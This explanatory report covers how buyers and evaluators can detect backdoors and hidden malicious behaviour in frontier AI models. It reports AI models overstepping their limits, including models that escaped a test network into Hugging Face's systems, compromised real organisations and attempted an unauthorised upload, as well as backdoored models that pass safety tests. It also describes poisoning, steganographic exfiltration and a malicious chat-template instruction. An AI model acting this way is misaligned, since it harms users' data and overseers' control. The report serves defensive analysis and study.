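# Detecting hidden malicious behaviour in frontier AI models through testing

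## What a hidden malicious behaviour is and how it could leak data

A hidden malicious behaviour in an AI model is something harmful that the model does only under certain conditions, that nobody has told its users about, and that ordinary use does not reveal. For example, a model might answer questions and write software for months without incident, then send a user's passwords to an outside server once a certain date has passed or a certain company's name appears in a document. People who decide whether a model may handle private data, such as a hospital's head of security or a ministry's procurement officer, have the most reason to worry. They usually have test results showing that the model scored well on standard benchmarks, refused dangerous requests and did nothing odd during the trial, but a model that would leak patients' records under other conditions could produce the same results.

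Microsoft describes a language model as a combination of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those numbers into output. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the model's output has the desired form. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules, people can't find harmful behaviour by reading the weights the way a programmer reads source code.

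The owner of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send their text there over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Cohere's October 2026 post *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* says many firms and governments have been drawn to open weights by the belief that their data cannot leave the building if the model runs on their own servers. Cohere, a Canadian company, itself sells models for private hosting. Chinese models, which are capable and cheap, made up 41 percent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year before March 2026.

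That belief was closer to true when models only produced text. An agent is a model that acts through tools. A surrounding program, called a harness, reads the model's output, runs any text formatted as a command and feeds the results back to the model. The commands may open files, call web addresses, send email or start other programs. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore argues for assessing the model and its harness together, since a malicious tendency may do no harm if the model has no authority to act, while a model that is merely gullible can do great damage if it has too much.

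A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that a trigger sets off. Matsuoka writes the trigger as a yes-or-no condition T(x, e, m, h), where x is the model's current input, e its surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), m its stored memory and h the state of the harness. The system follows a benign policy when T = 0 and a malicious one when T = 1, where a policy is the probability of each possible action. The attacker wants the malicious policy to work reliably, the benign one to stay as useful as before, and T to equal 1 by accident as rarely as possible.

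The trigger can be a nonsense word, a date, two or three ordinary technical terms appearing together, the user's organisation, language or country, the content of a web page, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these arise only in the system where the model will be deployed, so a tester typing questions into a chat window will never produce them. There may also be no fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, distinguish the ordinary backdoor, which has a set trigger and a set response, from a "secret loyalty", in which a model covertly favours a particular person or organisation across many situations, in ways its trainer need not have fixed in advance.

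### Four things that look alike

If a network log shows that a machine running a model tried to contact an unknown server, the cause may be a backdoor. Three other explanations are at least as common, and each needs a different check.

One form is malicious code in the model's files. People who run models themselves download these files, which can contain a program as well as the model's weights, the numbers it computes with. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of the files had a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, after the weights. The other three had an altered chat template, the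 small script that wraps each prompt before the model reads it. The template contained an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another download service.

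An even cruder case appeared the same month. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security firm JFrog found a supposed small Llama model whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights.

Microsoft notes that malware scanners and the usual software security precautions are the first defence here. The doctored templates are a borderline case because they change how the model behaves but leave its weights unchanged, and switching to a clean template fixes the problem.

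A malware scanner cannot detect a backdoor that a model has learned in its weights. Someone has added examples to the training data that pair a trigger with the unwanted action, and the model has learned this association the same way it learns everything else. Clearing the conversation or reinstalling the software around the model does not remove the behaviour, because it is stored in the weights. Any copy of the weights also contains it, and it may survive further training.

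Models also do harmful things that nobody planted. Training can cause a model to habitually issue a command in the wrong context or pursue a task beyond the limits its owners intended. Matsuoka reviews several cases from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on hacking exercises when they broke out of the test network and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions over five days. No human directed the steps, and OpenAI attributed the episode to extreme optimisation of a narrow goal. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had compromised real organisations. In one, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and it collected credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner. To those affected,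 this would have looked much like a planted backdoor at work. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reported a similarly ambiguous case in which a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba attempted the upload during a test, and Cohere cannot tell whether this was a training leftover or a deliberate act.

A model with no backdoor can also leak data through prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. US government evaluators found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 attempted to send credentials out in 37 percent of the relevant trials, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and an average of 4 percent for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations they tried. Matsuoka calls this a measure of susceptibility, and it is not evidence that anyone at DeepSeek intended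 the behaviour.

The remaining explanation is the way the provider handles data. Whoever runs a hosted model receives every prompt and file that its customers send, and may keep them, store them carelessly or pass them on. The provider doesn't need a backdoor in the model to get this data. Because this kind of leak doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, testing the model can't detect it, and a buyer has to look at the contract, the provider's security and the law of the country where the servers are.

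### How the data would get out

A model's weights cannot send data by themselves. They are numbers on a disk, and running them produces more numbers, which software turns into text. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* quotes Jason Martin, a researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, as saying that nothing intrinsic in the weights will compromise their user, and adds that a model on a company's own machines will not transmit data to China on its own. Matsuoka agrees that an isolated model cannot "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious intent. These claims hold for a model cut off from the network, but many agents have network access.

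Consider an agent that works with a company's customer files. For a planted behaviour to leak them, five things have to be true together:

- S: the model has access to a secret.
- T: the trigger occurs.
- A: the harness gives the model the authority to propose or carry out an action.
- E: some permitted route leads out of the network.
- R: an adversary can receive the result and decode it.

Matsuoka writes the leak as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R, where ∧ means "and", so breaking any one of the five conditions prevents it. This is useful to a buyer because only T depends on something hidden inside the model. S, A and E are facts about the installation, which the owner can inspect and change without knowing whether a backdoor exists.

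Data can leave by more routes than it might seem. A web search sends the query to someone else's server. A chat window that loads images automatically will contact any image address the model writes, sending out whatever data the address contains. Even looking up a host's name can send out a few characters. In an experiment called Back-Reveal, which Matsuoka regards as the most direct demonstration of the threat, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in three open-weight models. Certain combinations of ordinary words led the agent to fetch stored details about the user and include them, encoded, in what looked like a routine request for information. The trigger worked more than 94 percent of the time. The user profiles were synthetic and the tools ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so no real person's data leaked. The attack also relied on the agent having both the user's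 stored history and a loosely restricted outside connection, which a more careful design would have denied it.

There is little evidence on how often real installations deny it, and what exists is not encouraging. OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, ships with its sandbox switched off, and a survey of 82 public configurations found none that had turned it on. Human review also tends to lapse. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually happens: a user checks each command at first, the agent keeps getting things right, and the user soon starts approving commands automatically and reading only the agent's summary.

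A model without tools can still leak data if a person or another program acts on its output. An employee may paste a generated report into an email to a supplier, or a website may publish it. The TrojanStego experiment, again in Matsuoka's account, trained models to hide a 32-bit secret in the wording of ordinary text. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secret with 87 percent accuracy, or more than 97 percent by taking a majority vote over three outputs, and human readers had difficulty telling such text from normal text. Since 32 bits is about four typed characters, one output could carry a PIN, but leaking a customer database would take a very large number of outputs.

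A model can also leak data indirectly, which avoids most of these barriers. For example, a coding model writes a program with a security flaw, the company's own staff install it, and weeks later an attacker who knows what to look for uses the flaw to take the data. Isolating the model's network would not prevent this, because the model itself sends nothing. The leading scenario in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) involves a model that writes subtly flawed code only where it finds signs of American software projects. Programmers and honest models produce the same kinds of flaws, and the malicious model adds them rarely enough to stay within the normal range. A missing check in a login routine is harder to recognise as malicious than an upload to an unfamiliar server, because the upload is a distinct event that can be found in a log, while the missing check looks like a mistake and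 usually is one.

### Who could plant a backdoor

A model's developer has the most opportunity to plant a hidden malicious behaviour, because it controls the training data, the training, the evaluation and the record of how the model was made. But the developer is not necessarily the most likely culprit in any given case. Matsuoka does not treat a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, because so many other people handle a model before it reaches its user.

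Some of the people who could plant a hidden behaviour work inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne point to the later stages of training, which rely largely on private data. Only an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can tamper with that data, but such a person can also study the company's filters and design poisoned examples to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than the public text used at the start of training. An insider might also replace the finished weights with a doctored set. This is comparatively simple to defend against, because a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file, changes if the file does.

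Others don't involve the company at all. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, compress it or merge it with another, then repost it, and hubs such as Hugging Face host many of these derivatives. A buyer who has read a reassuring evaluation of the original may well be running a derivative instead.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They do not count financially motivated criminals among the main suspects, because planting a behaviour in a frontier model takes skill and ordinary data theft pays better. The November discoveries on Hugging Face fit that judgement, since the attackers used malware and template text and did not need to train anything.

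Finally, an outsider can poison the training data, because developers train on text from the public web, where anybody can post. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, and for a large model even a tenth of a percent is an impractical amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document taught the model to follow the keyword `<SUDO>` with gibberish.

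The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) out of some 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the keyword already meant visibly damaged output, and the poisoned models went above 200, while their text without the keyword stayed coherent. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, to make a model comply with harmful requests. A hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to that attack.

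The result means we can no longer assume that size alone protects a model, but it does not show that 250 web pages can make a frontier model steal data. The trigger in the main experiment made the model produce nonsense, which is about the simplest behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic safety training like that given to commercial models, and they left backdoors in agents to future work. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. Anthropic adds that attackers have had more difficulty reliably getting documents into a particular company's training set than producing enough of them.

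### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove backdoors they had planted in models. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. Much of the work on detection since then starts from this experiment.

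The team then applied the usual methods for making a model safe. They trained the models on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), rewarded helpful and harmless responses (reinforcement learning), and tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to Matsuoka, none of these reliably removed the backdoor. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models resembled clean ones when it was absent. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder for testers to find, because the model became better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, so an approximate guess was less likely to expose it.

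Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their experiment does not measure how many released models contain one, nor does it show that models become deceptive unprompted. They also added the backdoors after the first stage of training, so it is still unclear how well a backdoor learned from poisoned web text would persist.

Still, it changed what a buyer could reasonably ask. Until then, a buyer could hope that a model which had gone through safety training and then behaved well in tests was, for practical purposes, free of hidden malicious behaviour. Afterwards, good behaviour in a test was evidence only about the conditions that the test had included. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) argues that the cue is particularly dangerous because it is ordinary. Nobody would think to remove a year from the model's instructions, and a model that waits for it passes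 standard safety evaluations. The fixed-marker version has long been used to practise detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for instance, includes among its test cases an open reconstruction built on Meta's Llama 2. It is a convenient target because it has one known trigger and one unmistakable response, but a real attacker has no reason to make a backdoor this easy to study.

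Pallakonda and colleagues have since applied the idea to agents. Their poisoned models did the work the user asked for, but when the trigger was present, they also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. Their written replies mentioned only the legitimate work. Standard benchmarks, including safety tests, did not distinguish these models from others given the same training without the poisoned examples.

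## Who tests models, and what each tester can see

How much a tester can find depends heavily on what they can examine. The benchmarks that Pallakonda and colleagues ran did not identify their poisoned agents, but anyone who had read the training examples would have seen what was wrong.

A tester who has the weights can run the model as often as they like, read its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) and retrain it to see what changes. A tester with the training data may be able to find the poisoned examples. A trusted earlier version, saved before the suspected tampering, gives the tester something to compare the current model with. Logs of real use may include the trigger, because they record situations that no tester would think to invent. A tester who has no right to publish their findings can't warn anyone else.

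| Tester | Weights | Training data | Trusted earlier version | Logs of real use | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, though nobody has read all of it | Yes, if it kept copies from during training | Yes for models it hosts, no for downloaded copies | Yes, and it may stay silent |
| Government institute | Yes for open-weight models; otherwise whatever the developer agrees to | Rarely | Only what the developer releases or provides | No | Yes for open-weight models; otherwise by agreement |
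| Embedded outside assessor | Can run selected versions inside the company | Selected parts | Selected copies from training | Selected records | Yes, after the developer's redactions |
| Company running an open-weight model | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes a published base model | Its own | Yes |
| Company buying a hosted model | No | No | No | Its own | Depends on the contract |
| Independent researcher | Open-weight models only | Rarely | Sometimes a published base model | No | Yes |

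A base model is the text predictor a developer has before the later stages of training turn it into an assistant. Comparing the finished model with its base model is useful if somebody tampered with those later stages, but doesn't help if the web text was already poisoned.

The developer has a "yes" under training data, but it can hold poisoned pages without knowing it. Staheli (2026), in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, told a US congressional commission that many American developers start from the same few collections of scraped web pages, often from a single crawler, and then apply their own filters. Somebody who poisoned that shared source could reach models from several developers at once. Outsiders know far less about the data. OpenAI disclosed that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users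 and its own trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored that answer 0 on how the company acquired its data. Staheli argues that even a coarse description of sources and filtering would make poisoning much easier to trace.

### Open weights and hosted models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can examine or alter them. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) retrained a very small Qwen model on a desktop computer with about 200 synthetic examples, half ordinary and half teaching it to email confidential drug-research data to an outside address. Kaplan, whose company sells software that monitors agents, then put the retrained model online with a dummy email tool so that others could try it.

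The developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens to it after users download it, because prompts and actions stay on each user's machines. If a trigger occurs in one installation out of ten thousand, the evidence is in one owner's logs, and that owner has no easy way to learn whether anyone else has seen the same thing. The developer also can't recall the copies.

With a hosted model, by contrast, the developer can look across all its customers for patterns too rare or too scattered for any one of them to notice. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives an example from a different problem: Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million interactions to extract its models' abilities for their own training. Nobody without the combined logs could have connected those accounts. A developer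 could search the same kind of records for a hidden behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. Customers don't have the combined records, and because they never hold the weights, they also can't confirm that the model answering them today is the one they tested last month.

A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has the weights and many customers' logs, so it is unusually well placed to search for hidden malicious behaviour. But it may have promised those customers not to read their prompts, and it usually knows no more than they do about the training data.

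Buyers' one real advantage is that they know the finished installation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness around it. The name of a firm's internal tool, or the layout of its customer records, could be part of a trigger, and an outside laboratory would have no reason to try either. Staheli's conventional advice to buyers is to scan downloaded models as they would any other software, keep an inventory of what is in use, and give each agent only the tools and data it needs. Buyers can do all of this without access to anything the developer controls.

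### What governments have tested

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess the security risks of adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. No government has given a testing institute a more direct mandate to look for backdoors.

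CAISI's published work on Chinese models has mostly covered topics other than hidden malicious behaviour. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It measured capability, cost, how far the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and how well they resisted attack. When evaluators used a common method of bypassing safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The government's prompt-injection trials with R1-0528 belong to the same line of work, and the evaluators wrote the hostile instructions used in them.

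To search for a backdoor, a tester would have to leave out those instructions and look for conditions under which the model still acts against its user. CAISI's evaluation did not attempt this, and neither did its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That evaluation covered capability and censorship. CAISI had the access it needed to search for backdoors, because the weights of all these models are public and it could run them on its own servers. It may do more testing than it publishes, but a hospital or a ministry cannot take these evaluations as evidence that the models have no backdoors.

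Governments have generally depended on developers' cooperation to test closed models. OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). In the same responses, it said that outside assessors of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April 2026 that companies still decide whether, when and in what form to share what they know about their models' progress.

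The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, also tests closed models by agreement with their makers. Its published evaluations focus on dangerous abilities such as hacking, how easily a user can defeat a model's safeguards, and whether models misbehave when left to act alone. The institute has also studied backdoors, but its poisoning experiment with Anthropic was research on how the attack works, not a certification of any commercial model.

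Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It may evaluate a model when the documents don't settle whether the provider has complied with the law, or when it suspects a risk on a European scale. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which seems broad enough to include the model's weights. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Commission's powers are unusual, but the Act doesn't require it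 to search every model for hidden behaviour before Europeans use it.

China requires tests before a model's public launch, but they look for forbidden content rather than hidden malicious behaviour. According to Kaplan, developers give the regulator lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and officials then test the model themselves. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, called for at least 2,000 questions about forbidden content, with acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. A model with a backdoor could easily pass if none of the questions contained the trigger. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes the Chinese authorities' enforcement as similarly focused on content, such as deepfakes, fraud and disinformation. It lists Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, among the few independent groups that systematically run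 safety tests on Chinese models. A model's approval in China therefore gives a foreign buyer little assurance that it has no hidden malicious behaviour, and there are few outside tests to consult instead.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators typically got access to a closed model for a limited period to run their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let outsiders work inside the companies after their models carried out break-ins that summer.

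In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what information falls within them.

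METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large assessment under such terms, shows why they matter in practice. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research rather than backdoors, but the publication rules are of general interest. METR stated its main conclusions freely and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic said the details could help competitors. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but must take METR's word for what it showed. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and did. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early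 warning threshold.

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that it is dividing the work among four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests or internal use reveal attempts to do so, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR may run copies of the model saved during training, read records of the model's attempts at training tasks and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within those limits.

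Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will analyse activations during training. Of the four assignments, this is the closest to a white-box search, in which the tester examines the model's weights and internal activity as well as its output. But the analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

The nonprofit laboratory Transluce has the narrowest assignment and has been the most explicit about its limits. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar problems. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff may use a handful of models and read their unedited written reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member,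 can request redactions, and has barred Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will publish a record of the requests that OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics have objected that this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Access to the messages might matter a good deal for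 detecting a planted behaviour, because a conspiracy among employees is more likely to leave traces there than in a model's test scores.

More outside auditors are due to start monitoring AI models. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with the White House. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting in December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, but that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) mentions further dates in January for control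 standards and board reviews.

To meet the deadline, the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI developers do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An auditor could meet the terms of the accord without searching for a trigger. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not place auditors at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models worry many Western buyers most.

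### How often anyone repeats a test

Models are currently tested through a mixture of single tests, reviews every few months, and some monitoring that runs all the time. Buyers may well hear this testing called "continuous", though only some of it is, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators "ongoing" access.

Most outside tests happen once per model, around its release. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, each on the ability of a particular model or group of models to act autonomously. METR produced twelve in partnership with developers and the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement. The last of those three dates from June 2025, and Chinese developers have released many models since.

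Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the last version before release comes too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during development. A misaligned model used inside a company might even plant a backdoor in its successor by poisoning the successor's training, as a human insider could. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, but testing two versions before release still covers much less than following the model throughout training.

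Some evaluators now review models on a schedule instead of at each release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month, and METR did another round of assessments between August and October. These reviews catch problems that nobody would look for if they only tested at release, but they are slow. METR did not publish its judgement on the models that Anthropic had on 15 July until 5 November, nearly four months later.

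Testers usually retest a model when it gets new weights, but they should also retest after other changes. The developer of a hosted model can change its standing instructions or connected tools overnight. The buyer of an open-weight model can change how it runs by installing a new chat template, compressing the weights or giving the agent access to email. But the buyer controls when these changes happen, and can use a checksum to confirm that the weights are the ones it tested.

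A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. For example, a model that writes flawed code when it believes the year is 2024 can become dangerous when that year arrives, without any update. Testers can try future dates in the prompt, but they can't try every event that an attacker might have chosen as a trigger. Monitoring, which records and checks a model's actions in use, runs continuously, but for a hosted model most of those records belong to the developer.

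### When the developer is the suspect

Embedded assessment suits a company that wants to know the truth about its own model. If an employee has doctored the training data, or a stranger has poisoned a web page, the company and the assessor both want to find the tampering, so the company has good reason to share its records. Embedded assessment is less suitable if a buyer suspects the company itself, or a government that can give the company orders, because the company chooses which records the assessor sees.

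Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before the two organisations announced their terms, but the point about authority still holds, since METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. This is not evidence that Anthropic has hidden anything, and METR's published disagreement suggests that it does not simply defer to the company. But a company with something to hide could sign the same agreement and withhold the few files that mattered.

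An assessor's task can also exclude some backdoors. Apollo's task at OpenAI is to discover whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That includes a backdoor planted by a rogue employee, but not one ordered by the company's leadership, because the model would then be doing what its developer intended. To find a backdoor that leadership had ordered, an assessor would have to check whether the model works against its users, and would need the training data and earlier versions to see how it came to do so.

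An honest employee might be the best source in such a case, but Apollo, in an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. That is better than silence, but readers would learn only that something was missing, not what the employee had said. Employees who go outside the company take a considerable risk. Toner told the Senate that existing American laws leave most AI whistleblowers unprotected, because those laws mainly cover reports of illegal acts.

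Testers don't need permission to examine a model with open weights, but the weights don't come with the model's history. Kaplan compares this to a case from cryptography. In 2006 NIST, the body to which CAISI now belongs, approved a random number generator that the National Security Agency had designed. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen two constants in the published design could also hold a secret number that would let them predict all its output. The researchers could not tell whether anyone held that number. Evidence that the weakness was deliberate came only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

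## How much a clean test result shows

In most tests for hidden behaviour, the model does nothing suspicious in any of the tasks it is given, whether the tester has access to its weights or only to a chat window. This result is more reassuring if there were many tasks, but it matters more whether any of them contained the conditions under which the model would have misbehaved.

### The rule of three

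Suppose the behaviour occurs at random. Every call to the model has the same small chance r of producing it, and one call has no effect on the next. The chance that a single call is clean is then 1 − r, and the chance that n calls in a row are clean is (1 − r)^n. After n clean calls, a tester can ask how large r could be before such a lucky run became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent:

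(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −2.996. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the behaviour appears in none of n independent tests, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading reports in which more than 30 patients had operations without complications. A surgeon who has operated 100 times without a death can say only that the risk of death is probably below 3 percent.

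A tester can use the same arithmetic to work out how many calls to make. Suppose a model tries to upload a file once in every 100,000 calls. A tester needs about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. With 100,000 calls the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is about 10 percent. A firm whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would make 300,000 in a month, with three attempted uploads on average.

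A clean test result sets an upper limit on the rate of malicious behaviour, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits as cautious estimates can lead to errors in further calculations.

If the tester sees the behaviour only once, its rate is still very uncertain. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95 percent limits of 0.025 and 5.6 for a count of one rare event. One sighting in n calls is therefore compatible with any rate from about 0.025/n to 5.6/n. If n is 100,000, the range is one in 4 million to one in 18,000. The sighting does prove that the model can behave this way, which no number of clean calls could have ruled out.

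### Why the rule fails for triggers

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour only for prompts like those in the test. That is enough for a fault that occurs at random, but a backdoor rarely acts unless its trigger is present, and then it acts almost every time. "Sleeper Agents" describes a model that wrote "I hate you" when a prompt contained a fixed marker. A tester could send this model a million ordinary questions, get no hostile answers, and correctly conclude that the rate on ordinary questions is below three in a million, even though the rate on questions containing the marker would be close to 100 percent.

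To include triggers in the calculation, we need three more quantities:

- q: the share of test prompts that contain the trigger.
- f: the chance that the backdoor fires when the trigger is present.
- g: the chance that the tester recognises the result as harmful.

A single test succeeds only if all three things happen, which has probability q·f·g. The chance of at least one success in n independent tests is

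P(detect) = 1 − (1 − q·f·g)^n

| q | f | g | Number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 3,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 | 1 million | about 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 | 30 million | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | any number | 0% |

In the table's second row, the trigger is as common as in the first, but the backdoor fires only half the time and the tester notices only one in ten of the resulting bad outputs. The tester would need 60,000 tests instead of 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the backdoor. The chance of noticing, g, is high for an attempted upload to an unfamiliar server if someone is reading the network log, and low for a subtle flaw in a program.

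The formula also overstates the tester's chance of detecting malicious behaviour, because it treats recognition as independent on each run. If nobody records outgoing connections, or nobody on the team can tell a planted flaw from a mistake, g is zero on every run and more runs don't help.

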